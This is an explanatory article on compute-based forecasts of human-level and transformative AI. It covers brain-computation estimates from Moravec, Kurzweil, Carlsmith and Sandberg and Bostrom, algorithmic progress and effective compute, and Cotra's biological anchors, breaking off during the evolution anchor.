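# Brain-compute comparisons and algorithmic progress in AI timeline forecasts

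## How a compute-based forecast turns a brain estimate into a date

Some forecasts of human-level artificial intelligence start from an estimate of how much computation the human brain performs. The forecaster uses it to estimate how much computation (or "compute") an equally capable machine would need, then works out when AI developers will be able to afford that much. Researchers have made forecasts of this kind since 1988. The most influential, Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), gave a median date of about 2050 for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. By 2026 that date looked far too late. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from that year, attributed most of the error to one input, the speed at which algorithms improve.

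The subject therefore involves two separate questions: which biological quantity should set the amount of compute that AI needs, and how fast better algorithms reduce that amount. The answers to both go into the same short calculation.

### Totals and rates

A FLOP is a floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. FLOP counts the total amount of computation, while FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, is a rate. Many writers use "flops" for both, which is confusing here because brain estimates are rates and the compute needed to build an AI system is a total.

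Joe Carlsmith's report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy estimates, in FLOP/s, how much computing power would match the brain. Cotra's central figure, which draws on that report, is about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Training GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP. Dividing this total by the brain's rate gives a length of time, 10⁸ seconds, rather than a ratio of GPT-3's compute to a brain's. GPT-3 therefore used about as much compute as one brain uses in three years.

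Numbers this far apart are easier to compare in orders of magnitude (OOM), or factors of ten. Going from 10²³ to 10²⁶ FLOP is 3 OOM. A doubling is about 0.3 OOM.

### Training a model and running it

Modern AI systems are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky describes training as massive trial and error. In his example, a network starts in a random state and guesses whether a photo shows a dog or a cat. It then receives the correct answer and adjusts its parameters slightly, repeating this process perhaps a million times. Running the network afterwards means using it with the parameters fixed.

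Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token, a model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP per token. Training takes more computation per token, because after each guess the computer has to work backwards through the network to find out how each parameter should change. This backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass that produced the guess, because it involves two sets of calculations, one for the weights and one for the inputs (*CWM*, 2025). Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) therefore estimated in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that training takes about 6N FLOP per token. They left out some computation that grows with the length of the text the model considers at once, which was small for the models they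 studied. The factor of 6 is still standard, and *ScAn-Bench* (2026) also uses it.

For a model trained on D tokens, then:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

After training, processing one token takes 2N FLOP, so training takes as much compute as running the finished model on 3D tokens, far more than any single use. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, was part of what *Improving compute efficacy frontiers with SliceOut* (2020) called an "unprecedented race" towards larger networks. It uses about 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP to process one token, and training it took as much compute as processing hundreds of billions of tokens.

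Running compute, the rate of computation needed to operate a trained system, is the quantity to compare with a brain estimate. GPT-3 needs about 10¹² FLOP/s to process a few tokens per second, roughly the pace at which people read. That is about three orders of magnitude below Cotra's figure for the brain, which is consistent with Karnofsky's remark that such models would have to grow another 100 to 1,000 times to come within range of a human brain.

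So a brain estimate says something about the cost of running a human-level system, and nothing yet about the cost of training one. To get from the rate to a total, the forecaster has to multiply by an amount of experience. Cotra measures this in "subjective seconds", where one subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in a second. In simplified form:

compute requirement = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds of training

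The second factor is much harder to determine. In a 2022 guide to Cotra's report, the research group Epoch AI points out that "compute to train the human brain" has no single obvious meaning. The training could mean one childhood or the whole of evolution, and Cotra worked through six such interpretations, which she calls anchors.

### The crossing point

The other side of the calculation is how much compute developers can afford. The compute in the largest training run equals the money spent on it multiplied by the number of FLOP a dollar buys, and both factors have grown over time.

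Epoch AI's *direct approach interactive model* defines algorithmic progress as improvements that reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. If a new method halves that compute, a forecaster can either halve the estimated requirement or count each FLOP as two. The second option gives effective compute, which is physical training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from algorithms since some base year.

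Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, applied the idea to the years from 2012 to 2018. The compute in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold over that period, and their test case suggested that algorithms became 25 times more efficient. Because researchers had more compute and could do more with each unit of it, the two factors multiply, to 7.5 million. They meant that someone who only scaled up 2012 methods would have needed 7.5 million times as much compute as in 2012 to keep pace.

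Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, on how quickly AI might go from useful to fully general, writes effective compute as a product of three terms. With a requirement on the other side, it gives the condition for a date:

spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency ≥ compute requirement

Spending is in dollars, algorithmic efficiency has no units and equals 1 in the base year, and the requirement is the FLOP it would take to train the target system with base-year algorithms. The forecast date is the first year in which the left side is at least as large as the right side.

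Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. In Hernandez and Brown's case, 5.5 OOM of compute and 1.4 OOM of algorithms make 6.9 OOM of effective compute. Yearly growth rates add up in the same way. Call the total growth rate g, in OOM per year, and suppose that it stays constant. Write E for effective compute in the base year and R for the requirement. Then:

years until the crossing = (log₁₀ R − log₁₀ E) / g

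The numerator is the distance still to go, in OOM. If the forecaster has the requirement wrong by k OOM, the numerator changes by k and nothing else does, so the date moves by

k / g years.

Applying the rule to published figures requires converting every growth rate to the same unit, orders of magnitude (OOM) a year. A quantity that grows by a factor of f each year gains log₁₀ f OOM a year, and one that doubles every T years gains about 0.3/T OOM a year.

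### An invented example

Suppose that a brain runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and that a machine as capable as a person needs 10¹⁴ subjective seconds of training, or about three million years of experience. Training would then take 10²⁹ FLOP. A single computer as fast as the brain could run the finished system in real time, but would need three million years to train it. To finish in 10⁷ seconds, or about four months, developers would need ten million such computers.

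In the base year, the largest training run costs $1 million and a dollar buys 10¹⁷ FLOP, so effective compute is 10²³ FLOP, 6 orders of magnitude (OOM) short of the required 10²⁹. Each year, spending grows by 0.25 OOM, FLOP per dollar by 0.10 and algorithmic efficiency by 0.15, so effective compute grows by 0.5 OOM. It reaches the requirement after 6 / 0.5 = 12 years.

| Case | Requirement | Growth (OOM per year) | Years until crossing |
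|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 10²⁹ FLOP | 0.5 | 12 |
| Requirement ten times larger | 10³⁰ FLOP | 0.5 | 14 |
| Algorithms gain 0.65 OOM a year, not 0.15 | 10²⁹ FLOP | 1.0 | 6 |
| Both changes | 10³⁰ FLOP | 1.0 | 7 |

The choice of biological quantity determines how much compute is required, while algorithmic progress helps determine how soon that requirement is met. Faster algorithmic progress brings the forecast date forward and also makes the biological choice matter less, because a tenfold error in the requirement shifts the date by two years at the slower rate and one year at the faster rate.

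According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year (0.56 orders of magnitude), while later figures from Epoch AI put the growth at 10.7-fold (1.03 orders of magnitude). Growth of 12 orders of magnitude, the scale discussed in the retrospective, would take about 22 years at the first rate and about 12 at the second.

Forecasters rarely commit to one value for the compute requirement. Cotra spreads probability over a wide range of values, and the chance that the compute is affordable by a given year is the share of that probability at or below the amount developers can afford by then. By the same rule, 10 OOM of uncertainty about the requirement becomes 20 years of uncertainty about the date if g is 0.5, and 10 years if g is 1.

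### When growth is not constant

The rule holds exactly only if g never changes and spending has no ceiling, and neither is realistic over several decades. Cotra caps spending on a training run at 1% of the GDP of the largest country, and Davidson caps it at about 1% of world GDP. Once spending reaches the cap, it can grow only as fast as the economy, and 3% growth adds just 0.013 OOM a year.

Once spending hits a ceiling, each further OOM takes longer. If nobody in the invented example ever spends more than $1 billion on a training run, spending reaches that limit in year 12, just as effective compute reaches 10²⁹ FLOP, so the original date doesn't change. But a requirement of 10³⁰ FLOP is met in year 16 instead of year 14, because only hardware and algorithms are still improving, at a combined 0.25 OOM a year. If those had ceilings too, effective compute would never reach a large enough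 requirement, and the forecast would give no date.

Davidson's own numbers show a milder version of this. In a simplified model, he assumes effective compute grows by about 0.7 OOM a year at first, then by 0.4 once the largest training run can no longer use a growing share of the world's AI chips. He averages this to 0.5 and applies it to a gap of 4 OOM, which gives 8 years. The 4 OOM is his guess at the distance between AI that could readily perform a fifth of cognitive tasks and AI that could perform all of them. Growth can also speed up. In his full model, where AI systems gradually take over more of the research, the same gap takes about 5 years.

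Training compute also faces a less obvious limit, because part of its recent growth has come from longer training runs. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that runs have lengthened by about 1.4 times a year, which adds 0.15 OOM a year to compute growth. On this trend, runs would last a year by around 2029, and Epoch AI thinks longer runs are unlikely under current conditions. Once runs stopped lengthening, developers would have to add chips faster to keep training compute growing at the same rate.

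The algorithmic term assumes that some amount of compute, however large, would have been enough with base-year methods. This seems fair over short spans but strained over long ones. Hernandez and Brown guess that scaling up DQN, an early game-playing system, to match AlphaGo at the board game Go could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more. If the baseline is brute-force search, they say the ratio becomes so astronomical that it may not have much meaning.

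### Different targets

Forecasters also differ in what kind of AI they are predicting. "Human-level" AI usually means a system that can do the full range of mental work that people can. Davidson's version, which he calls AGI (artificial general intelligence), is AI that could readily perform essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. "Transformative" AI is defined by its effects. Cotra's target is a single trained model that, if many copies were run, would change the world's course as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Karnofsky means AI that can automate all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology.

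A system that was brilliant at research but very poor at many other tasks might be transformative without being human-level. A human-level system might also change little if it cost too much to run in large numbers. Forecasters still often use one compute requirement for both. Davidson, for example, uses Cotra's training compute estimates as estimates for AGI and compares his median of 2043 with her model's 2053.

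Cotra's calculation estimates the year in which a developer could afford the compute to train such a model, which is a narrower milestone than either target. Karnofsky notes that the developer would still have to hire researchers, run experiments and, perhaps hardest, find a way to give the AI a huge number of tries at the tasks that matter.

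## Forecasts based on running a brain, 1988 to 2020

In the earliest of these forecasts, forecasters estimated how many operations per second the brain performs, projected when a machine of that speed would be cheap enough, and expected human-level AI at around that time. They left out the other half of the compute requirement, which is the amount of experience a machine needs in order to learn. Instead, they assumed that researchers would have adequate software by the time the hardware was available.

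### From the retina to the whole brain

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that he was working on stereo vision for computers in the early 1970s and found his machine hopelessly slow. He compared switching events in the brain with switching in computer circuits and got a rough figure of 10¹² operations per second. AI researchers' computers then performed about a million. His adviser, John McCarthy, thought existing computers were fast enough and the field lacked ideas.

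By the mid-1980s Moravec had a more careful method, which started from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He chose it because its function seemed fairly well understood and because robot vision programs already did something similar. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gives the arithmetic. The optic nerve has about a million fibers, each carrying a signal about an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, and the retina processes about ten images a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. Matching the retina therefore takes:

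10⁶ detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10⁹ instructions per second

To get from the retina to the brain, Moravec multiplied by the difference in size. In his 1988 book *Mind Children* he scaled up by the number of neurons and arrived at 10¹³ operations per second. In 1998 he switched to volume, since neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so the estimate rose to 10¹⁴. (Moravec counted instructions, while later writers count calculations or FLOP. The difference is small compared with the spread of the estimates.)

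The method assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computing for its size as the retina does. In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec granted that most of the brain remains mysterious, but thought its neurons do about as much work as those in the visual system. Anders Sandberg questioned this in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), pointing out that the retina is flat and highly specialized, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may compute much more. His rough count of signals between groups of cortical neurons gave 10¹⁶ per second, 100 times Moravec's figure. Moravec replied that his estimate could be too high or too low. The retina may do an unusual amount of computing for its size because vision matters so much, or it may do less because evolution had less room to improve a tissue that has to stay thin and transparent.

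Moravec also checked his estimate against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the work of a general-purpose computer running 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, about 1/30 of Moravec's figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of 1/30. But nobody had measured that efficiency, and a much larger or smaller brain estimate would have fit equally well with a different guess.

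### Moravec's changing dates

Moravec's dates changed a lot, mostly because he changed his mind about how much anyone would pay. In 1974 he thought that an effort on the scale of the Apollo program could reach 10¹² operations per second within about ten years by connecting a million single-chip computers. By the end of the decade he had given up on an Apollo program for AI and thought a supercomputer might reach that speed in 20 years. In *Mind Children* he expected 10¹³ operations per second from a $10 million supercomputer before 2010 and from a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. The 2010 date is only for the supercomputer hardware, though people sometimes give it as his date for human-level AI. The personal computer is 4 OOM cheaper than the supercomputer, and he allowed about 20 years for that drop in price, which implies that computing would get cheaper by 0.2 OOM a year.

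Moravec raised his brain estimate tenfold in 1998 but kept the same date for a cheap machine to match it. Computer performance had begun to double every year (0.3 OOM), and on that trend home computers would reach the new estimate of 10¹⁴ before 2030. He now dismissed the supercomputer route. The largest machines of 1998 were already within a factor of 100 of his target, but he saw no reason to tie up a $20 million asset to imitate one person when millions of real people were available. He underestimated future AI budgets. By 2020 a leading AI system could cost $100 million to train, according to a report by Kahn and Mann quoted in Carlsmith's study of the brain.

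In 2009 Moravec wrote that closing the gap would take another 20 or 30 years, apparently because he thought computing costs had been falling more slowly since 1990. Grace (2015), who reports the revised forecast, knew of no evidence for such a slowdown and found recent hardware prices in line with Moravec's earlier estimates.

The 1988 prediction did well as a hardware forecast. In 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10¹³ operations per second. That met Moravec's specification several years early and at a little over half the price he had forecast. But nobody had software that could make such a machine think like a person, and roboticists couldn't get time on it.

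### Why Moravec expected the software in time

Moravec argued that AI software improves as fast as researchers' hardware does. Between 1960 and 1990, he wrote, general computing power grew about 100,000-fold, but the computers AI researchers used stayed at around a million instructions per second. Researchers bought cheaper machines rather than faster ones, and their field stalled. Once their computers began to improve in the 1990s, programs began to read print, recognize speech and drive cars across the country.

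He expected the rest of the software to come from robotics. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) described robots that would repeat the evolution of animal minds in stages: reptile-like machines around 2000 to 2010, then robots that learn like small mammals, then robots that simulate their surroundings before acting, and finally robots that reason, around 2030 to 2040. Each stage needed much faster computers than the one before. In *Rise of the Robots* he gave 2040 as the date for a freely moving machine with human intellectual abilities. He therefore allowed only a decade or so between the arrival of sufficient hardware and human-level AI.

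The economist Robin Hanson objected that Moravec had picked favorable examples. Chess, vision and speech recognition had improved with hardware, but many AI researchers had avoided those fields because computing speed seemed to limit progress there. They worked instead on problems where the main limit seemed to be how much a program knew, and where faster computers might not help. Moravec answered that these researchers had made a giant mistake by trying to capture only the conscious surface of thought. In his view, most intelligence is unconscious and needs trillions of operations per second as well as trillions of bytes of knowledge. The later success of large neural networks trained on text supports his view, although much of the computation they needed went into training, which his estimate left out.

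Pressed further, Moravec called computer power "the pacing factor for AI" and sketched a simple model. In it, a standard computer runs 100 million instructions per second in year 1, and the computing power available at a given price doubles each year. Full AI needs 10¹⁴ instructions per second, a million times as many, or about 20 doublings. A thousand researchers with standard computers therefore succeed in year 20. Firing half of them and doubling the computing power of each remaining researcher moves the date up to year 19. If there are ten researchers, each with a $10 million supercomputer, the hardware is ready in year 14.

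In every version of the model, AI arrives when the hardware does, as long as researchers have made the necessary discoveries by then. The model doesn't determine how long those discoveries take. Hanson said it needed to specify how many rounds of trial and error AI requires, what resources each round takes, and how the number of rounds depends on researchers and computers. Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough, but he thought the total was manageable because evolution had produced natural intelligence in at most about 10¹⁸ survival experiments. He added that engineers had already done much of the same work. But 10¹⁸ is a very large number, and he didn't estimate how many experiments remained.

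### Kurzweil and Legg

The inventor Ray Kurzweil counted connections between neurons instead of scaling up from the retina. Kurzweil (2001), in *the Law of Accelerating Returns*, multiplied three round numbers:

10¹¹ neurons × 1,000 connections each × 200 calculations per second = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second

He expected $1,000 to buy this much computing around 2023. He called the estimate conservatively high and pointed out that even an error of several orders of magnitude would shift the date by relatively few years. If price-performance doubles every year, an error of one order of magnitude shifts the date by about 3.3 years. He expected the growth rate to rise, which would make the shift smaller.

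Kurzweil said that brain-scale hardware was necessary but not sufficient, and in Edge's *The Singularity* he called the software the more controversial part of his forecast. He mainly proposed developing the software by copying the brain. He expected scanners to improve exponentially, and by 2030 he expected robots the size of blood cells to travel through the brain's capillaries and map its connections from inside. He also expected computers to learn by reading the world's books and journals within the second decade of the century. Language models have developed in a way much closer to this second route.

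Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* gave the argument a date. As the forecasting research group AI Impacts reconstructs it in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), he argued that the resolution of brain scans and the size of brain databases were each doubling about once a year, and that working models followed closely behind the data. Computers would therefore pass the Turing test, with intelligence indistinguishable from a person's, by the end of the 2020s. AI Impacts objects that this shows only that software will develop fast in some sense. Kurzweil never compares its speed with that of hardware or expresses it in years, so it's unclear why software and hardware should arrive together. He has nevertheless kept to his date, and in Next Big Idea Club's *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity* he repeats a prediction from 1999 that AI will reach human level by 2029.

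Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, reached a similar date while giving hardware a smaller role. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg (2009) extended the trend in supercomputers to about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s by 2020, which was close to the 4 × 10¹⁷ or so that the Fugaku supercomputer had that year. He concluded that computing power was unlikely to hold back human-level AI, and that the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. More computing power would still help, because it makes the search easier and allows less efficient algorithms to work.

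Legg therefore had to forecast the algorithms themselves, which he did by looking at neuroscience and machine learning. Experts told him that they already had a fairly good idea of how the brain learns from reward and would understand it within ten years. The cortex looked much harder, and he doubted that neuroscientists would explain it soon, but he guessed that machine learning would produce something able to fill its role within about a decade.

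For the previous ten years Legg had predicted roughly human-level AI in 2025. When he wrote his beliefs down as a probability distribution, 2025 remained the most likely year, the average was 2028, and he gave a 90% probability to the years from 2018 to 2036. In the comments, Carl Shulman asked how he could be so confident when other people with similar expertise disagreed. Legg replied that very few people followed theoretical neuroscience, general AI design and the growth of computing all at once, and that those he had asked gave roughly similar estimates, though he admitted this was probably a biased sample.

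Legg's forecast has changed very little since. In a later interview, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he gave a 50 percent chance that an artificial agent able to do the cognitive tasks most people typically do would exist by 2028. He expected AI that covers the full range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years after that.

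### Emulating a brain

Some estimates of the brain's computing power are far higher than Moravec's or Kurzweil's, partly because they measure the computing needed to emulate a brain, which means simulating its physical workings closely enough to reproduce what it does. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined this in 2008. The computing needed depends on the simulation's level of detail. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists the three levels that participants in Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop found most plausible, and the earliest year in which $1 million might buy enough computing for each.

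| Level of emulation | FLOP/s | Year, on the trend for ordinary computers | Year, on the trend for supercomputers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neural network (when each neuron fires) | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 |
| Electrophysiology (electrical activity within neurons) | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 |
| Metabolome (chemistry within cells) | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 |

Moving from the simplest level to the most detailed adds 7 orders of magnitude to the compute required, which delays the forecast date by 45 years on one price trend and 25 on the other. At a given level, switching between the two trends moves the date by 23 to 43 years.

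AI Impacts also made an estimate without simulating neurons, based on communication instead. It measured communication in traversed edges per second (TEPS), or how quickly a computer can follow links between points in a large network. Treating signals between neurons as steps along links, AI Impacts put the brain at 0.18 × 10¹⁴ to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. In the supercomputers it examined, communication and arithmetic rose together, at a little under 2 billion TEPS for every 10¹² FLOP/s. If the brain had the same ratio, it would perform between 0.9 × 10¹⁶ and 33.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. This is a large assumption, and AI Impacts had not investigated it. A computer's ratio reflects what its designers wanted it to do, and a brain could easily be much better at communication than at arithmetic.

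### Carlsmith's four methods

The most thorough treatment is Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He consulted more than 30 experts to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough, given the right software, to do any cognitive task the brain can do. The machine need not resemble a brain, and a cleverer design might need much less computing power. He compares the problem to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many are enough for a similar bridge but not the fewest that would do.

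He gives most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which estimates the compute needed to model the signals that brain cells send each other. According to his summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), the brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each neuron fires about 0.1 to 1 times a second. Each time a neuron fires, it sends a signal (a "spike") through its synapses. He estimates that a model needs perhaps 1 to 100 FLOP to represent the effect of one spike at one synapse.

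| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes per second | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| FLOP per spike at each synapse | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Total FLOP/s | 10¹³ | about 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁷ |

A model also has to compute when each neuron fires. Carlsmith allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, which again comes to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons. He thinks learning probably fits within this range too, and that other kinds of signaling in the brain add little, because they are slower, less precise, rarer or less clearly relevant to what the brain can do.

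Most of the difference from Kurzweil's figure comes from the firing rate. Kurzweil assumes that each connection performs 200 calculations a second. With Carlsmith's middle values of 0.3 spikes a second and 10 FLOP per spike, Kurzweil's 10¹⁴ connections would need only 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Carlsmith notes that many similar estimates assume a higher firing rate than his.

The range could still be wrong in either direction. Other researchers have trained a deep neural network to reproduce the behavior of a single neuron, and scaling up from that model could imply about 10²¹ FLOP/s for the whole brain. Modeling timing, or the branches through which neurons receive signals, in more detail would also raise the total. But if many neurons are noisy or redundant, modeling each one takes more compute than necessary. The same kind of counting also tends to overstate the FLOP/s of computers, whose true capacity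 is known. Carlsmith finds the reasons for a lower figure more persuasive, though he notes that it is generally easier to show that an amount is enough than that it is necessary.

The functional method is Moravec's approach with newer data. Carlsmith objects that the retina does more than detect edges and motion. It also anticipates movement, signals when something expected is missing, and adapts to changes in light. Neural networks that predict the output of retinal cells suggest 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the retina alone, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. The whole brain is 10³ to 10⁶ times the retina, depending on whether one scales by volume, neurons, synapses or energy. Multiplying Moravec's retina figure by this range gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain, and multiplying the neural network figures gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. Carlsmith treats the higher range as only weak evidence, since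 these networks may use far more computation than the task requires.

Carlsmith also bases an estimate on the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes. An efficient image classifier needs about 10⁹ FLOP per picture, or 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at the ten pictures a second that people can recognize. The visual cortex has 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons, so simple scaling gives only 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOP/s for the whole brain. But this leaves out the visual cortex's contributions to movement, prediction and learning. After considering such adjustments, he takes the visual cortex as weak evidence that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s isn't much too low.

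Carlsmith derives an upper bound from Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If each FLOP in a model stands for at least one erased bit in the brain, the model needs no more than 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Carlsmith does not consider this limit method conclusive, but several of his experts were quite confident in arguments of this kind. He only briefly discusses his remaining method, the communication method, which takes the same general approach as AI Impacts' estimate.

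Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that the task requires more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. He stresses that these are personal judgments, and neuroscientists have no consensus on the question. His estimates leave room for a substantial chance that the answer lies between the two figures, which are six orders of magnitude apart.

### What a brain's worth of hardware costs

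In 2020 an Nvidia V100, a graphics chip widely used for AI, cost about $10,000 and performed up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, or 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar. For the mid-2020s, Next Big Idea Club gives Kurzweil's figure of half a trillion calculations per second per dollar, 50 times as much. Chips can do more calculations per second at lower precision, so the last column below is probably too low if a brain model needs the precision that the 2020 figure assumes.

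| Estimate | Operations per second | Cost in 2020 | Cost at Kurzweil's later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | $1,000 | $20 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | $10,000 | $200 |
| Carlsmith, central | 10¹⁵ | $100,000 | $2,000 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | $2 million | $40,000 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking network | 10¹⁸ | $100 million | $2 million |
| Carlsmith, under 10% chance of needing more | 10²¹ | $100 billion | $2 billion |
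| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrophysiology | 10²² | $1 trillion | $20 billion |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, metabolome | 10²⁵ | $1,000 trillion | $20 trillion |

The $1,000 machine Moravec forecast has arrived ahead of 2030, whichever of his two estimates of the brain's computing power is used. Kurzweil's is late, since by his own later figure $1,000 buys only a fortieth of the computing power he attributed to the brain. The hardware for Sandberg and Bostrom's simplest level of brain emulation now costs close to the $1 million in their forecast, some years after the date they gave for supercomputers and well before the date they gave for ordinary computers.

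These prices cover arithmetic only. A working system would also need enough memory, and enough bandwidth to move data to the processors in time. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich that would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of its synapses. Izhikevich didn't have that much memory, so his program regenerated the simulated anatomy at every time step.

Even so, the table poses a problem for the view that hardware determines when human-level AI arrives. If 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, a well-funded laboratory could have bought that much computing power well before 2020, yet human-level AI did not follow. Either the true figure is much higher or the software was much further behind than Moravec and Kurzweil expected. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky later argued against the whole method of using the brain's computing power to predict when AI will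 arrive.

### Running a system and creating it

Carlsmith warns against reading his estimate as a forecast, because it covers only the compute needed to run a human-level system, not to train one. His example is ResNet-152, an image classifier that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times as much. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, played about 5 million games against itself in training, which would take a person playing ten games a day well over a thousand years.

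Moravec and Kurzweil had to argue separately that programmers or brain scanners would deliver the software in time. Training a machine learning model uses computation and data to produce software that nobody would know how to write by hand, so forecasters can measure at least part of the software problem in FLOP. Carlsmith left that estimate to his colleague Cotra.

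## The 2020 shift to training cost and its six anchors

Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative model and when a developer could afford it, whereas earlier forecasters had asked when a computer as fast as a brain would become cheap. In a 2021 interview, she said that the older forecasts tended to put human-level AI somewhere between 2010 and 2030. She thought this was too early because the forecasters had underestimated how hard it is to find the right program once the hardware exists. In her forecast, the brain's speed is only one input to an estimate of the computation needed for training.

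Open Philanthropy wanted a forecast to guide its grant-making. According to Cotra, the most important question was whether transformative AI had a realistic chance, at least 10%, of arriving by 2036. If so, funding people already working in machine learning made sense. If nothing was likely for 30 years, slower projects such as broad education would look better. She also thought people were split between expecting human-level AI any day, because brain-scale hardware was already cheap, and expecting it in something like 70 years. Estimating training cost makes the dates in between easier to defend, since training can cost far more than running one brain-sized model and still become affordable within a few decades.

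Cotra made the target more precise by defining a transformative model as one that would make the world economy grow ten times faster, doubling in about two and a half years instead of 25. A "virtual human" who could do remote work as well and as cheaply as a person would meet this definition. A model with gaps in its abilities could also qualify if it was better than people at other things.

Cotra's estimates are for 2020 algorithms and allow researchers a few years to work out how to apply them at a much larger scale. She released the report as a draft and called the numbers "very much in flux" in the accompanying post, *Draft report on AI timelines*.

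Two of her six anchors, the lifetime and evolution anchors, take a total amount of computation directly from biology. The three neural network anchors and the genome anchor start from the speed of a brain and use trends in machine learning to estimate how much training a model of that speed would need.

### One lifetime of learning

For the lifetime anchor, Cotra supposes that a machine could learn about as efficiently as a child. She allows 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, for a person to go from birth to peak productivity. With Carlsmith's central figure for the brain, this gives:

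10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

That is only about ten times the compute that DeepMind used in 2019 to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft. Cotra thought that machines would need more than a child does, and put the median 3 OOM higher, at 10²⁷ FLOP. She described the size of this shift as somewhat arbitrary, but gave several reasons for it.

The most direct reason is that machine learning systems had already trained on far more experience than a person gets. A person would need about 100 lifetimes to read GPT-3's training text. OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2, trained for about 200 lifetimes, and AlphaStar for 10,000. None of these systems was close to transformative. Evolution may also give babies a head start, such as an intuitive grasp of faces, language or physics, which a machine would have to learn or researchers would have to build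 in.

Cotra also drew on a brief comparison by Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised her on the report, of human technology with its natural counterparts. Manufactured products tended to be 1 to 3 OOM worse than natural ones in the energy they use while operating, but 3 to 5 OOM worse in what it takes to make them. She thought a lifetime of brain activity was more like what it takes to make a brain than what it takes to run one.

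The resulting distribution is very wide, with a standard deviation of about 5 OOM and a long tail towards higher values, but Cotra considered this anchor unlikely to be right. It could be right if a transformative model needed only 10¹¹ or 10¹² FLOP per subjective second, a thousandth or less of the brain's rate, and could learn from feedback that arrived within seconds. It could also be right if a brain-sized model could learn from far less data than existing trends imply. Cotra saw no good reason to expect either, though critics later argued that she had dismissed the anchor too quickly.

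### All of evolution

The evolution anchor assumes that developers' methods are no more efficient than natural selection. To estimate how much computation evolution used, Cotra multiplies the time since the first neurons appeared by the combined rate at which all animals' nervous systems compute.

Very small animals account for much of this. Roughly 10²¹ nematodes, a group of tiny worms, are alive at once. One well-studied species has about 7,500 connections between its neurons, and Cotra allows 10⁴ FLOP/s for each worm:

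10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s = 10²⁵ FLOP/s

Today's human population adds nearly as much, about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, but there were far fewer people, or none, for almost all of this history. Nervous systems appeared around 600 million years ago, which Cotra rounds to 10¹⁶ seconds:

10¹⁶ seconds × 10²⁵ FLOP/s = 10⁴¹ FLOP

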